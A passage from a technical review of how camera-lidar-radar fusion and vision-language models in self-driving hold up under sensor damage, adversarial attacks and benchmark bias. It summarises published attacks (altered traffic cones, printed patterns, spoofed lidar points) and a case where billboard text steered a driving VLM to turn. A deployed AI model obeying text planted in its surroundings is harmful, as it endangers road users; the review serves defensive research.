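A network never trained on lidar alone still scored 45.5 when tested that way, but one never trained on cameras alone scored only 3.0 with just cameras, although half of its training examples included camera images. When both sensors are available, training mostly improves how the network uses the more informative one, and the network never has to rely on camera features without lidar.

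Wang and colleagues also trained the two halves of UniBEV as separate detectors, which reached 36.9 mAP with cameras and 57.8 with lidar. The difference between the sensors themselves therefore accounts for roughly 21 points in this design. When training hid the cameras but never the lidar, the combined model's score with cameras alone was 34 points below the separate camera detector's. When training hid each sensor equally often, that score was within 2 points of the separate detector's.

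Essl and colleagues used a similar mix of examples to train SB-BEVFusion, their single-network version of BEVFusion, and compared the results:

| Available sensors (mAP) | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.9 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| Lidar only | 56.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| Cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

SB-BEVFusion scores about 3 points higher than UniBEV with both sensors, but UniBEV scores 15 points higher with cameras alone. SB-BEVFusion's lead with both sensors may come from differences in training, not from a trade-off between peak accuracy and a usable fallback. Wang and colleagues trained UniBEV without data augmentation (varying the training examples artificially), which lowers scores. When they trained a version of BEVFusion under the same conditions, with dropout, it scored 58.7 with both sensors against UniBEV's 64.2.

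The difference in camera-only results probably does come from the design. BEVFusion and SB-BEVFusion estimate a depth for each part of the image and project it outwards, while UniBEV collects information from the images for each grid square. When Wang and colleagues trained detectors on cameras alone, one detector using the first method scored 28.1 and one using the second scored 40.9.

Dropout helps much less when the sensor is damaged but present. Essl and colleagues ran the three detectors on five of MultiCorrupt's kinds of damage. Averaged over all 15 tests, BEVFusion scored 52.7 NDS, SB-BEVFusion 53.2 and UniBEV 52.5. Training with blank inputs doesn't necessarily prepare a network for inputs that are plausible but wrong. UniBEV's fusion weights also stay fixed after training, unlike those of Grace-BEV, so they don't adjust to fog.

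These results also show that resistance ability can make a model look more robust simply because its clean score is lower. UniBEV gets 0.766 and BEVFusion 0.749, even though UniBEV's average score on the damaged data is slightly lower.

### Repairing features before fusion

Thai and colleagues leave an existing detector as it is and insert small networks at the points where its fusion step reads camera and lidar features. Each one adds a correction:

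repaired feature = original feature + γ × correction

The scale γ starts at zero, so the system initially behaves exactly like the original detector. During training, Thai and colleagues damage the images and lidar points and adjust only the inserted networks, based on how well the unchanged detector then finds the objects. The aim is to produce features that the detector can use, even if they differ from the features of undamaged data. In the car, the inserted networks receive no information about the kind of damage.

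The main test used Focals Conv-F, a camera-lidar detector, on KITTI-C, the counterpart of nuScenes-C for the older KITTI recordings. The score is average precision for cars over 20 kinds of damage at five severities. Repair raised it from 73.7 to 77.0 and left the score on undamaged data almost unchanged, at 86.0. Most of the gain came from the camera side. The gain was largest in bad weather, and in snow the score rose from 34.6 to 54.7. The extra networks added 3.5 milliseconds to a running time of 43.5 milliseconds.

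On nuScenes the benefit was small. Repair raised MoME's average score under damage from 62.2 to 63.2 mAP but lowered its clean score by half a point. Scores improved for only 11 of the 21 kinds of damage, and the score under crosstalk was still very low, at 16.3. With no lidar data at all, repair slightly lowered the score, as expected of a method that needs some data to work from.

Thai and colleagues trained the camera repair on twelve kinds of image damage at severities 1 to 3 and tested it up to severity 5, so the KITTI-C gains hold for damage stronger than the training examples. Separate results for kinds of damage left out of training would make these gains more convincing.

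### A segmentation model inside the detector

Another remedy is to replace the camera encoder with one trained on far more images. *RoboFusion* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the image encoder of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a vision foundation model that outlines objects in images. SAM was trained on 11 million images with over a billion outlines. RoboFusion passes the encoder's features to the detector and uses neither SAM's outlines nor any language.

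On KITTI, Song and colleagues built on Focals Conv-F, the same detector that Thai and colleagues repaired. The two groups' scores for the unmodified detector differ by less than a point, so their results can share a table:

| Car detection on KITTI-C (average precision) | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv-F | 34.8 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 81.0 |
| With feature repair | 54.7 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 82.4 |
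| With SAM, unchanged | 45.1 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 79.2 |
| With SAM, fine-tuned with the detector | 57.4 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 82.1 |
| With SAM, pre-trained on driving images | 80.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| PV-RCNN (a lidar-only detector) | 52.4 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 |

SAM's unchanged features help considerably in fog, modestly in snow and rain, and not at all in strong sun. Fine-tuning adds between 3 and 12 points. The largest gain comes from the extra pre-training, in which the encoder learns to reconstruct clean driving images from damaged copies with three-quarters of each image hidden. RoboFusion combines this encoder with three more modules and scores 85 or 86 in all four conditions, close to its score of 88 on clean data.

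That last result is weaker evidence for foundation models than it seems. For the pre-training, Song and colleagues made the damaged images with the same generator that produced KITTI-C, covering the same four weather conditions and all five severities. The encoder had therefore learned to undo the kind of fog and snow that the test contains. With SAM's original pre-training and the other three modules, the system scored 68.5 in snow, 59.1 in rain and 74.4 in fog. These figures are a better guide to weather the network hasn't trained on, and they are still much higher than the original detector's.

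In fog, PV-RCNN scored 35 points more than Focals Conv-F without using the camera, though the comparison is loose because they are different networks. Neither feature repair nor SAM with its original pre-training closed that gap.

A better image encoder cannot clean up noisy lidar points. On nuScenes-C, RoboFusion averaged 63.9 mAP across all types of corruption, against 61.4 for BEVFusion, but with Gaussian noise in the lidar points it scored 57.8 against BEVFusion's 60.6. RoboFusion's largest version is also slow, running at 3.1 frames per second on an Nvidia A100, half the speed of TransFusion, the detector it extends on nuScenes. A version with a compact SAM runs at 6.0 frames per second and scores only 1.4 mAP lower in bad weather.

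### Different recipes for the same fog

Scores from different corruption benchmarks are not comparable, even when the damage has the same name. In nuScenes-C's fog, DeepInteraction and BEVFusion keep 78% and 79% of their mAP. In MultiCorrupt's fog, DeepInteraction keeps 58% of its NDS and BEVFusion 75%. NDS usually falls less than mAP, so the change of metric can't explain DeepInteraction's much larger loss on MultiCorrupt. BEVFusion's clear lead there comes from the way the benchmark simulates fog.

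The benchmarks also differ in severity. nuScenes-C has five levels and MultiCorrupt has three. Thai and colleagues tested MoME only at the second nuScenes-C level. They treat published scores as context and base their claims on detectors they reran with the same damage. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) adds another test set, in which snow, fog and motion blur affect both sensors at the same severity. The paper describes earlier methods as damaging only one sensor at a time, although MultiCorrupt had applied these three to both sensors two years earlier.

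How a model is trained matters just as much. With no lidar data, BEVFusion scored 0.0 mAP in the Grace-BEV study and 1.1 in the test by Essl and colleagues, but 22.6 when Wang and colleagues trained it with dropout.

### Reliability maps for the planner

Detection scores don't show whether a car drives better. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests its network, VG-SAF, in the CARLA driving simulator. The network takes in a front camera image and lidar data and outputs the points the car should drive through. It also estimates reliability for each small region of the image and the lidar map. If mud covers only a corner of the lens, a single trust value for the whole camera would either trust the muddy part or reduce the weight of the clean part.

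The training data come from software that damages clean inputs in thirteen ways, eight for the camera and five for the lidar. For every pixel, it records a severity M between 0 (untouched) and 1 (destroyed). The network learns to predict a variance V that follows

log V(damaged) = log V(clean) + αM

With α = 3, a destroyed pixel should have about 20 times the variance of a clean one. These variances have a target that depends on where the damage is, unlike MambaFusion's.

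VG-SAF then multiplies the features of each region by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number, so a higher variance can only reduce a region's influence. A second factor splits the weight between the two sensors, giving each at least 15%. This all happens before planning, so the planner receives features in which the damaged regions have already been scaled down.

Tao and colleagues drove 36 simulated routes with persistent faults. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. They compared VG-SAF with TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar features through attention but has no estimate of damage:

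| Damaged sensor (driving score) | Equal weights | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF leads in every row, though scores vary by 5 to 7 points between runs and there were only three runs. With a damaged camera, a camera-only network scored 18.4. Adding a healthy lidar with equal weights brought no benefit. The score was 14.7, a difference within the variation between runs.

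Tao and colleagues give no driving scores for undamaged sensors, so some of VG-SAF's lead could come from driving better overall. The test faults were also of the same thirteen kinds as in training, though with new random settings and some greater severities. A separate test with plain random and elliptical masks is more reassuring. With both sensors about half destroyed, the typical error in the planned path was 1.3 metres without reliability weighting, 0.4 metres with the trust factor alone and 0.3 metres with both factors.

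The network barely reacted to a shift in the camera's colours, which raised the variance by a factor of only 1.1. The training software had given colour shifts a severity of 7% at most, so the network learned to treat them as minor. That may be right for most of the scene but wrong for a traffic light, whose colour the lidar cannot measure.

A more general problem is that the two sensors' variances are on different scales, as if the hand calculation above gave one sensor's σ in metres and the other's in feet. As damage to the lidar rose to 90%, the average weight on its features fell from 0.25 to 0.01. The same damage to the camera lowered its weight only from 0.50 to 0.38. When Tao and colleagues damaged both sensors together, the weight on the camera went up, because the lidar's variance grew faster.

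When a sensor's signal disappears completely, the network can no longer identify which regions are reliable. For that case, Tao and colleagues suggest a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback driving mode.

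## Deliberate interference with one sensor or several

Unlike fog or mud, an attacker can search for the disturbance that does the most harm. Engineers often count on sensor fusion to protect against an attack on one sensor, but it only helps if the network relies on the intact sensors when that one fails.

Few researchers have tested whether combining sensors protects against deliberate attacks. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception from 2019 to 2025. Seven examined attacks on fusion, and 15 included real-world tests. Papers reporting successful attacks on a single sensor often recommended adding fusion without testing whether it would have stopped the attack.

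### Cameras and radar, one disturbed at a time

The broadest test of this kind uses radar instead of lidar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five published fusion networks on nuScenes recordings. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to surfaces in an image.

The team disturbed the front camera's images in eight ways: three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens. They disturbed the radar points by giving them wrong distances, removing some or adding false ones. Each disturbance came in three strengths and required no knowledge of the network. The team disturbed only one sensor at a time. The table gives the results at the strongest setting. For the distance networks, these are average errors in metres, so lower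 is better.

| Disturbance | RADIANT (mAP) | CRN (mAP) | RC-PDA (error) | Cam&mmWave (error) | DORN (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera tests: none** | 36.3 | 47.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 27.2 | 35.3 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| Median blur | 27.1 | 35.3 | 2.4 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| Bilateral blur | 28.5 | 37.3 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Vertical motion blur | 27.2 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
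| Horizontal motion blur | 27.1 | 35.3 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Radial motion blur | 27.1 | 35.4 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| Rotational motion blur | 27.1 | 35.8 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Extra lens | 27.0 | 36.6 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| **Radar tests: none** | 38.0 | 57.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Distances wrong by 200% | 36.5 | 53.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 70% of points missing | 37.0 | 55.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% more points, all false | 37.2 | 53.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

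The undisturbed scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so proportional changes are safer to compare than changes in points. Camera disturbances lowered the two detectors' mAP by about a quarter, and radar disturbances lowered it by at most 8%. Each distance network's error grew three- to fivefold under its worst camera disturbance, though some other camera disturbances less than doubled it. Wrong radar distances raised the errors by 13% to 21%, and missing or false radar points raised them by at most 4%. Moderate disturbance was enough to cause most of the damage. Even the mildest vertical motion blur raised Cam&mmWave's error from 2.0 to 7.2 metres.

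RADIANT's score fell to about 27 under nearly every camera disturbance, and CRN's to about 35. The scores probably varied so little because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera, one of six on the nuScenes car. Once blur had wiped out the front view, stronger blur could do no more harm, and the detectors would keep scoring from the other five cameras. If so, the detectors lost about a quarter of their overall score but detected almost nothing in the direction of travel, even with a working radar facing that way.

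Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how the networks use radar. The detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filter removes false radar points, but it would also remove correct ones on a pedestrian the camera had missed. Radar can therefore refine the camera's detections but rarely add to them.

These numbers don't transfer to lidar, because lidar points are much denser than radar points and camera-lidar detectors usually depend more on the lidar. BEVFusion kept about 97% of its NDS when MultiCorrupt damaged only the cameras. But a camera-lidar network probably also fails when the sensor it uses to propose objects fails.

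### Camera and lidar: from two disturbed sensors to one

Early work on camera-lidar systems assumed that an attacker had to affect both sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) reasoned that as long as one sensor stays correct, some fusion method could in principle rely on it. They then attacked both at once with a traffic cone whose subtly altered shape affected both the image and the point cloud.

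The fusion software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, failed to detect the altered objects more than 91% of the time. In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. A real lidar missed printed versions in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up both the camera and the lidar missed them at 85% to 90% of positions. Cao and colleagues needed full knowledge of the target software, though objects made for one fusion method also worked against others about 75% of the time.

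Other results from that year suggested that the camera was more vulnerable than the lidar. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) hid cars from detectors more than half the time with one object on the roof, and the image contributed more to the failure than the lidar points did. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) defeated a camera-lidar detector by altering only the image.

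Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, extended this to six camera-lidar detectors, including BEVFusion, and found all six vulnerable. A printed pattern on a target vehicle reduced the detectors' average confidence in that vehicle from 0.728 to 0.156, although its lidar points had not changed. A fusion method that relied on the lidar could have found the vehicle, as Cao and colleagues' premise implies, but none of these trained networks did so reliably.

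A pattern on the road, away from any object, affected only two of the six networks. It lowered BEVFusion's score from 88.6 to 55.3 mAP, and the score of the unrelated network also called BEVFusion from 82.4 to 35.3. Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to the image encoder. Both networks use an encoder that relates distant parts of an image to one another, so a disturbance on the road can change the features of a pedestrian several metres away. When the team retrained the first BEVFusion with an encoder that works on small neighbourhoods of the image, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects.

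Cheng and colleagues also photographed three people at a real crossing and replaced the front camera's images in recorded frames with the photographs. The detector's average confidence in the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217 when the pattern was on the road. The attacker needs full knowledge of the network and recordings of the scene. The road pattern's effect had almost vanished at 10 metres, and they did not test a complete car.

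Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) showed in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* that interfering with lidar alone can also hide a car from a fusion detector. They added a limited number of false lidar points and left the image unchanged.

### Checking one sensor against the other

If a fusion network doesn't reliably detect conflicts between its sensors, a separate check can look for them. This check needs a camera detector and a lidar detector that run independently.

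The software uses the calibration to project the 3D box of each object the lidar detects into the camera image, then looks for a camera detection in the same place. A common measure of the match is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the value passes a threshold, the software can also compare class, size and distance. It flags any detection from either sensor that has no match in the other.

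A pedestrian half a metre wide, standing 30 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, projects to a box 21 pixels wide. If the camera has turned sideways by half a degree, the box lands 11 pixels off, and its intersection over union with the correctly placed box drops from 1 to about 0.31. At one degree the two boxes no longer overlap. A check with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag real pedestrians because of ordinary calibration drift.

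Flagging a conflict between sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, which makes it harder to choose a response. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that excludes inconsistent detectors by majority vote, but a vote can't settle a disagreement between only two detectors. The paper's Volkswagen ID.3 test car makes an emergency stop when its detectors conflict. To limit false alarms, the software compares only objects inside a "safe zone" that it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size.

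In a car park, Aslam and colleagues put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera detector reported a truck, and the lidar detector found no vehicle. When the poster entered the safe zone, the software raised a flag and the car stopped. Because the box was a real obstacle, stopping was right whichever detector was correct. A poster beside the road would be a harder test. The demonstration did not include a count of false alarms, and the team has not yet tested the switch to a simpler backup detector.

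*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a milder response, in which a mismatch only marks an object for inspection. A vision-language model receives the camera image with the location marked, an unmarked close-up, and a description of the conflict. If it judges the detection false, the software can drop the object. This decision expires after a set time, or earlier if the sensors agree again. The software also doesn't treat invalid lidar data as evidence that nothing is there. Because the model relies on the camera image, it may confirm the error if the camera is the disturbed sensor.

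### Conflicts without an attacker

Sensors also disagree in ordinary driving. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes:

| Objects (%) | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 |
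| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 |
| Within 10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 |

Of the objects that at least one detector found, 45% were found by only one. With about 31 labelled objects per frame, that is roughly ten conflicts in each, all over real objects, so a car that stopped for every conflict would never move.

The true burden could be lower or higher. The study counts a detection as a miss unless it overlaps the real object on the ground by at least 0.3, so an error of about a third of a metre is enough for a pedestrian to count as missed. Camera detectors often misjudge distance by more than that, and a check that compares boxes in the image would not flag many of these errors. But the figures also leave out false detections, which would add conflicts.

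Conflicts between the camera and lidar detectors also follow a pattern. Both detectors find a car 89% of the time when it is within 30 metres and has at least 50 lidar points, so a conflict there is suspicious. A cone or pedestrian with fewer than five points is detected only by the camera more than half the time, so a missing lidar detection means little. The study used these patterns to map how reliable each sensor is at each place around the self-driving car, which raised BEVFusion's score by 1.1 mAP. A consistency check could use the same map to raise an alarm only where a conflict is unusual.

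Glass and fog are harder because they break these expectations. A shop window can show the camera a reflection of a pedestrian while the laser pulses pass through to the shelves behind. In fog, droplets can create false lidar objects close to the car while distant vehicles fade from the camera image, so both sensors can be wrong at once. Slowing down is sensible in fog, but braking hard for a reflection could cause a rear-end collision.

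### When both sensors are wrong together

A consistency check cannot flag an object that both detectors miss. If the misses in the table above were independent, both detectors would miss about 21% of objects, but the last column shows that they missed 31.2%. Distance explains part of the excess, since far objects are hard for both to detect. But even within 10 metres, both missed 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if the misses were independent. The altered cone would pass the check because both detectors would miss it. A software fault that froze both data streams at the same moment would also pass, since the old image and the old scan would match.

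False objects can also match across camera and lidar. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted a false car or pedestrian into both the image and the point cloud of 400 recorded scenes, and the detector accepted 85.5% of them. This is limited evidence about fusion, because their pipeline uses PointPillars, a network that normally takes lidar alone, and much of the success may come from a lidar detector accepting realistic lidar points. They edited the recordings and did not interfere with physical sensors.

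An attacker may be able to fool a system that combines camera and lidar by interfering with the lidar alone. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that crude false lidar points usually fooled three of four fusion detectors less than 5% of the time, because nothing in the image matched them. The detectors were much easier to fool when the false points lay on the same line of sight as a real car. A single camera doesn't measure distance, so the real car in the image was consistent with the false position. For every detector tested, nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away was vulnerable to some arrangement of false points.

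Comparing distances as well as image positions would catch some of these cases. Zhou and colleagues suggest a variant of the classical check that divides the gap between two distance estimates by the sum of their typical errors. In the earlier fog example, where the lidar reported 20 metres and the camera 40, the result is about 33, an obvious conflict. To work out which sensor is at fault, they propose predicting the current scene from the previous few moments and checking which sensor's readings differ from the prediction. They have not tested either idea.

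*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) supports using earlier frames to detect spoofing. Its method was more than 98% accurate on false cars that appeared in a single frame and detected more than 91% of them. Hallyburton and colleagues, however, moved false objects smoothly from frame to frame, which is much closer to the motion a system would predict from earlier frames.

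Text in a vehicle's surroundings can also interfere with models that read it, and *CHAI* (2025) treats this as a way to steer a vehicle without touching it. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a vision-language model given the command "Drive ahead" chose to turn right because a billboard read "TURN RIGHT". In another test, it ignored a real "Road Closed" sign.

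## A language model that answers without looking: DriveBench

A vision-language model (VLM) can answer a question about the road without using the camera image. To find out how often this happens, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DriveBench, which they describe in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* They gave the same models good images, damaged images and no images, and compared the answers.

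### The test

DriveBench takes its images from 200 moments in the nuScenes recordings and its questions from DriveLM, an earlier set of questions and answers about the same recordings. Each moment has six camera images, and each image has one undamaged and 15 damaged versions, which makes 200 × 6 × 16 = 19,200 images. The damaged versions show the effects of bad weather and light, water or dirt on the lens, failed cameras, motion blur and errors in data transmission. In a 17th setting, the model receives black images, so it has only the text of the question. DriveBench contains no lidar data.

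The 1,261 ordinary driving questions cover four tasks. The 400 perception questions are about what an object is doing or which objects matter, and the 61 prediction questions are about what the car should notice next. The 600 planning questions are about what the car should do, and the 200 behaviour questions are about the car's own steering and speed. GPT-4 used these questions to generate another 19,237 question-answer pairs about the damaged images, for a total of 20,498.

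Xie and colleagues tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4o, nine open models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Phi, InternVL and Oryx families, and two vision-language models adapted to driving, DriveLM (which shares its name with the question set) and Dolphins. The models answered in text, so the test does not show how a wrong answer would affect a car's path.

### One question, with and without the image

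One perception question gives the coordinates of an object near the centre of the rear camera's image. The options are "turn left", "going ahead" and "turn right", and "going ahead" is correct. Xie and colleagues printed two answers each from GPT-4o and the largest Qwen2-VL model, which has 72 billion parameters. All four answers were "going ahead":

| Model | Image | Reason in the answer | Score out of 100 |
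|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undamaged | In line with the road markings, no sign of turning | 100 |
| GPT-4o | Bit errors | Near the centre, so in line with the road | 80 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | Undamaged | A car in the lane ahead, moving the same way | 75 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | None | Near the centre, no visible sign of turning | 75 |

Bit errors, which are random faults in the image data, had wiped out the object completely. GPT-4o could still use the coordinates, because an object near the centre of the rear image is usually a car following in the same lane. Qwen2-VL reported no visible sign of turning, although nothing was visible. Its answer with the image was not well grounded either, because it placed the car ahead when the question was about the rear camera. Both Qwen2-VL answers got the same marks on every item of the scoring sheet.

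### Accuracy that barely moves

Half of the perception questions are multiple choice, with three options each. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models and for human volunteers:

| Correct answers (%) | Undamaged | Dark | Lost frames | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | 53.3 | 40.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 63.5 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 |
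| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 42.5 | 26.5 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 33.0 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 60.0 | 29.5 | 23.5 |

People saw only 15 moments per setting, so a single answer shifts their score by almost seven points, but the trend is clear. They averaged 61% across the 15 kinds of damage. GPT-4o did as well with a black image as with a good one.

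LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 50% in every setting because it always answered "going ahead", which was correct for half the questions. GPT-4o's 59% is only nine points better than that. It scored as well without the image, so those nine points could have come entirely from the coordinates.

Without an image, five of the twelve models stayed within three points of their normal score, while six lost 17 points or more. Dolphins scored below 10% with or without an image. A large drop is probably the better result. A model choosing at random would get 33%, so Phi-3's 17.5% suggests that it often declined to pick an option, and the scoring counts "I cannot tell" as a wrong answer.

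GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each answer to the open questions out of 100. GPT-4o's planning answers averaged 75.8 with good images, 75.4 with damaged ones and 73.2 with none. DriveLM's averaged 68.7, 67.6 and 65.2, but its prediction score fell from 44.3 to 4.7 without images. Advice to keep a safe distance and watch for pedestrians suits most streets, whatever the cameras show.

### Why the models pass

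A model can score well without looking at the image partly because the answers in driving data are lopsided. In DriveLM's original behaviour questions, 78.6% of the correct answers were "going ahead". A program that always prints "going ahead" would therefore score 78.6%, higher than a model that examines the image and gets 75% of each kind of answer right.

Averaging the accuracy for each of the three kinds of answer reverses the ranking. The program scores (100 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 33.3%, and the model still scores 75%. The program gets all 214 turns wrong, and turns are where a car's next move matters most.

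Xie and colleagues report that unbalanced data also affect training, because models fine-tuned on DriveLM tend to memorise the most common answer and repeat it even without an image. They resampled the questions for DriveBench to balance the answers, but a fixed reply still earns 50% on the perception questions, as LLaVA-1.5's result shows. They found the same imbalance in BDD-X, another collection of driving descriptions, where most actions are "stop" or "going ahead".

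The scoring also rewards plausible text. GPT-3.5 Turbo grades the answers without seeing the image. For multiple-choice questions, it compares the model's answer with the correct one and a short written description of the object, then gives 50 points for the right option and up to 50 for the explanation. For open perception questions, 30 of the 100 points are for clarity and grammar.

In one planning question, the object was a motorcycle behind the car and to its left, and the correct action was to keep going at the same speed. With the image, Qwen2-VL 72B mistook the motorcycle for a stop sign and recommended stopping, which scored 43 points. Without the image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary and recommended slowing down or stopping, which was also wrong but scored 77.

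The scores also depend on what information the judge has. One GPT-4o answer scored 86 when the judge had only the marking scheme and the correct answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well.

Older measures that compare wording are worse. ROUGE-L measures how much of the word sequence in an answer matches the reference answer. On planning questions, DriveLM scored 53.1 and GPT-4o scored 6.5. DriveLM still scored 46.8 without an image, because it had learned in training to phrase its answers like the reference answers.

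### Models that identify damage when asked

Xie and colleagues then asked the models directly what kind of damage each image had. GPT-4o was right 57% of the time for weather and 40% on average over five groups of damage. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which had answered "going ahead" to everything, correctly identified weather 62% of the time and motion blur 80%. But it was right only 16% of the time for transmission errors, so it may have favoured weather and blur as answers.

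In a second experiment, DriveBench mentioned the damage in the driving question itself, for example by referring to a snowy day. Accuracy fell by about 8 points on average for GPT-4o and 20 for LLaVA-NeXT. The models more often answered that they could not judge from the image. A car could slow down in response to such an answer, but in normal driving nobody tells the model that its lens is dirty.

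Their remedy, Robust Agentic Utilization (RAU), asks for them. A VLM, in this case InternVL2, identifies the damage and chooses a matching denoiser, a network trained to remove that one kind of damage. The cleaned images then go to an ordinary camera-based 3D detector, which needs no retraining. Weather rarely changes from one frame to the next, so the VLM needs to run only when conditions change. The team tested RAU with two detectors, averaging over six kinds of damage:

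| Detector (NDS) | Undamaged | Damaged | Damaged, with RAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 43.4 | 30.8 | 34.1 |
| BEVFormer | 51.7 | 30.6 | 35.4 |

The gains of 10.9% for DETR3D and 15.7% for BEVFormer recover about a quarter of the performance each detector lost to the damage. RAU uses a VLM sensibly, relying on it for a task that direct questioning showed it can partly do, and not for driving advice. The comparison doesn't include a small image classifier in the VLM's place, so it is unclear whether the task needs a language model. RAU also needs a denoiser for the damage that occurs, and choosing the wrong one could make an image worse.

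### Yes-bias, negation and artificial weather

Later studies have used finer tests than black images. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six small open models, including Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, on 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. They computed the correct answers from existing labels.

The models PaliGemma and SmolVLM each scored 66.7% on questions about bad weather. PaliGemma got 68% right when the correct answer was yes and 66% when it was no. SmolVLM got 44% and 86%, so it missed more than half the cases in which the driver needed to act. Moondream tended to answer yes instead and scored only 37% in clear daytime scenes, where precautions such as headlights are often unnecessary.

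The team also made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear scenes, leaving the streets otherwise the same. On average, the models changed 29% of their answers, ranging from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma. Fog should change the answer about headlights but not about whether there is a traffic light, and the study doesn't give the share of answers that ought to change, so these figures are hard to judge alone. Moondream's low figure fits its habit of saying yes. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but was 12 points less accurate than the best model, LLaVA-OneVision.

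The models did worse on negated questions, such as whether headlights are *not* needed. Five of the six got between 37% and 52% of the weather questions right, about what random guessing would give. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, got 73% right, but only 57% on a separate set of questions about junctions. When Gangisetty and colleagues only reworded the weather questions, 79% to 87% of the answers stayed the same.

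### Shuffled options and the next twelve seconds

A model that bases its answer on the scene should give the same answer when the options are reordered. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) shuffled each question's four options over several rounds and counted the question as correct only if the model was right every time. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 66.1% for GPT-4o, from 79.1% to 69.1% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and from 53.1% to 29.3% for CogVLM, an older open model.

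Guessing accounts for much of this. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets k + (1 − k)/4 of them right in a single round. GPT-4o's 76.2% gives a k of about 68%. The chance of guessing correctly four times in a row is 1 in 256, so GPT-4o should score about 68% over four rounds, close to its actual 66%. The same calculation predicts 38% for CogVLM, well above its actual 29%, so the order of the options probably changed some of its answers too.

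Chang and colleagues also showed the models five seconds of video and asked about the scene up to 12 seconds later. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 59.1% for questions about one second ahead to 31.6% for 12 seconds ahead. The accuracy of LLaVA-Video, which was trained on video as well as images, fell only from 53.7% to 43.4%. Some decline is unavoidable because nobody can know exactly what a street will look like in 12 seconds, but GPT-4o's much larger drop suggests that skill at describing a picture carries over poorly to predicting what happens next.

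One model was trained to predict, from past frames, the descriptions that its original version gave of the real future frames. Its accuracy at 12 seconds rose from 38.1% to 43.6%, while its accuracy on the present scene dropped by about one percentage point.

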